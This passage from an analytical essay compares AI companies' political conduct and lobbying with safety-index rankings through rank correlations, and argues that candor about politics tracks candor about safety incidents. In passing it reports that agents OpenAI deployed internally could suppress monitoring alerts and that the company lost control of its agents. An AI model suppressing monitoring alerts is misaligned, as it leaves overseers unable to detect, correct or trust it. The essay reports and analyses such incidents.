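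The table compares some defensible political rankings with the Index's order, which is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI.

| Political ranking, best to worst | ρ | Probability by chance, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| The same order as the Index | 1.0 | 1.7% |
| Google and Meta trade places | 0.9 | 8.3% |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | 0.7 | 23% |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI | 0.4 | 52% |

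The top two rows are plausible rankings on disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI have published more about their politics than the others, but it's debatable whether Google belongs above Meta. Google's payments to intermediaries are unclear, and Meta's committees have vague names that hide their sponsor. Whether the result passes the 5% test depends on that one judgment. The bottom two rows are plausible rankings on restraint. OpenAI ranks lower in these because of the subpoenas, and whether it ranks below xAI depends on how much of Musk's behavior toward opponents counts as the company's.

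Someone could also find a match by trying enough comparisons. There are three political tests and several measures of safety, and ten unrelated comparisons would have about a 15% chance of producing at least one perfect match or exact reversal. The White House study can't produce a statistically significant result for these companies because it leaves out xAI. The remaining four companies have only 24 possible orders, so a perfect match or exact reversal would occur by chance 8.3% of the time.

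More data would help, but little is available. A study would need about 30 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderately strong correlation of 0.5. The Index covers nine, and the four non-American ones deal mainly with other governments, so it would be hard to score their politics on the same scale. Even a perfect match among the other five would not show the cause. Anthropic might come first on both lists because its founders care about both politics and safety, because its business customers reward caution, or because it is young and has had less time to get into trouble.

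Following one company over time avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's worst known incident occurred while its politics were improving, which fits a simple prediction poorly. In 2026 it endorsed compulsory audits in May, spoke out against astroturfing in June, and lost control of its agents in July. The decisions that led to the attack may have been made before its politics improved, and a company can change its lobbying position much faster than its testing environment. Still, someone who judged OpenAI's safety by its politics that June would have become more confident shortly before the incident.

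The outside-threat explanation fits the timing of the subpoenas, which OpenAI sent during Musk's lawsuit, but not their breadth. Several OpenAI employees objected to the company's politics, which gives some support to the separate-departments explanation. That explanation would also predict OpenAI's mix of strong outside testing and heavy-handed legal demands.

### A narrower link: candor

The better-supported link is between how honestly a company describes its politics and how honestly it describes its safety problems. Lawyers and public affairs staff usually prepare a company's statements on both subjects, but they do not design its test environments. A company's politics could therefore be weakly connected to safety itself and much more strongly connected to what it tells the public about safety.

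OpenAI's record partly fits the idea that hard political conduct predicts conduct on safety. Its statement on political spending left out the California committee it had funded and Lehane's role in starting Leading the Future. On safety, it interpreted an ambiguity in its framework in its own favor, and California alleges that it misled the public about its controls and withheld details of incidents. In each case the company said something true, or arguably true, and left out what a careful reader would most have wanted to know. The allegations about incidents matter most, and no court has tested them yet.

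Other parts of the record point the other way. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute the order in which it used models internally and had them tested externally, though the answer was unflattering. In October it reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cited both in his complaint. A prosecutor can reasonably use a company's own admissions, but other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer.

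The Index's information-sharing grades also correspond fairly well to openness about political money, with Anthropic ahead on both and xAI behind on both. This is weaker support than it appears, because lobbying is one of the indicators behind those grades and the experts commented on it directly.

A similar link between how companies treat outside critics and how they treat employees who speak up is harder to find. The experts criticized Meta most sharply on this subject, for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from disparaging it, but Meta is not known to have sent a comparable set of subpoenas to AI critics. OpenAI did send such subpoenas, yet it is one of only two companies in the Index with a public whistleblower policy.

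Cross-industry research offers some indirect support for the candor link, since its strongest findings about lobbying concern how long misconduct stays hidden and how seldom regulators act on it. It is reasonable to ask for more outside verification from a developer that has already given a misleading account of its politics. This verification places little burden on an honest company, and the request doesn't require believing that the company's models are more dangerous than its rivals'.

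The California case may provide better evidence than any ranking. If the court makes OpenAI hand over its records of the 80 incidents, outsiders may be able to compare what the company knew on a given date with what it told the public and the state. Its political statements from the same months are already public, and several executives may have approved both those and its statements about the incidents.
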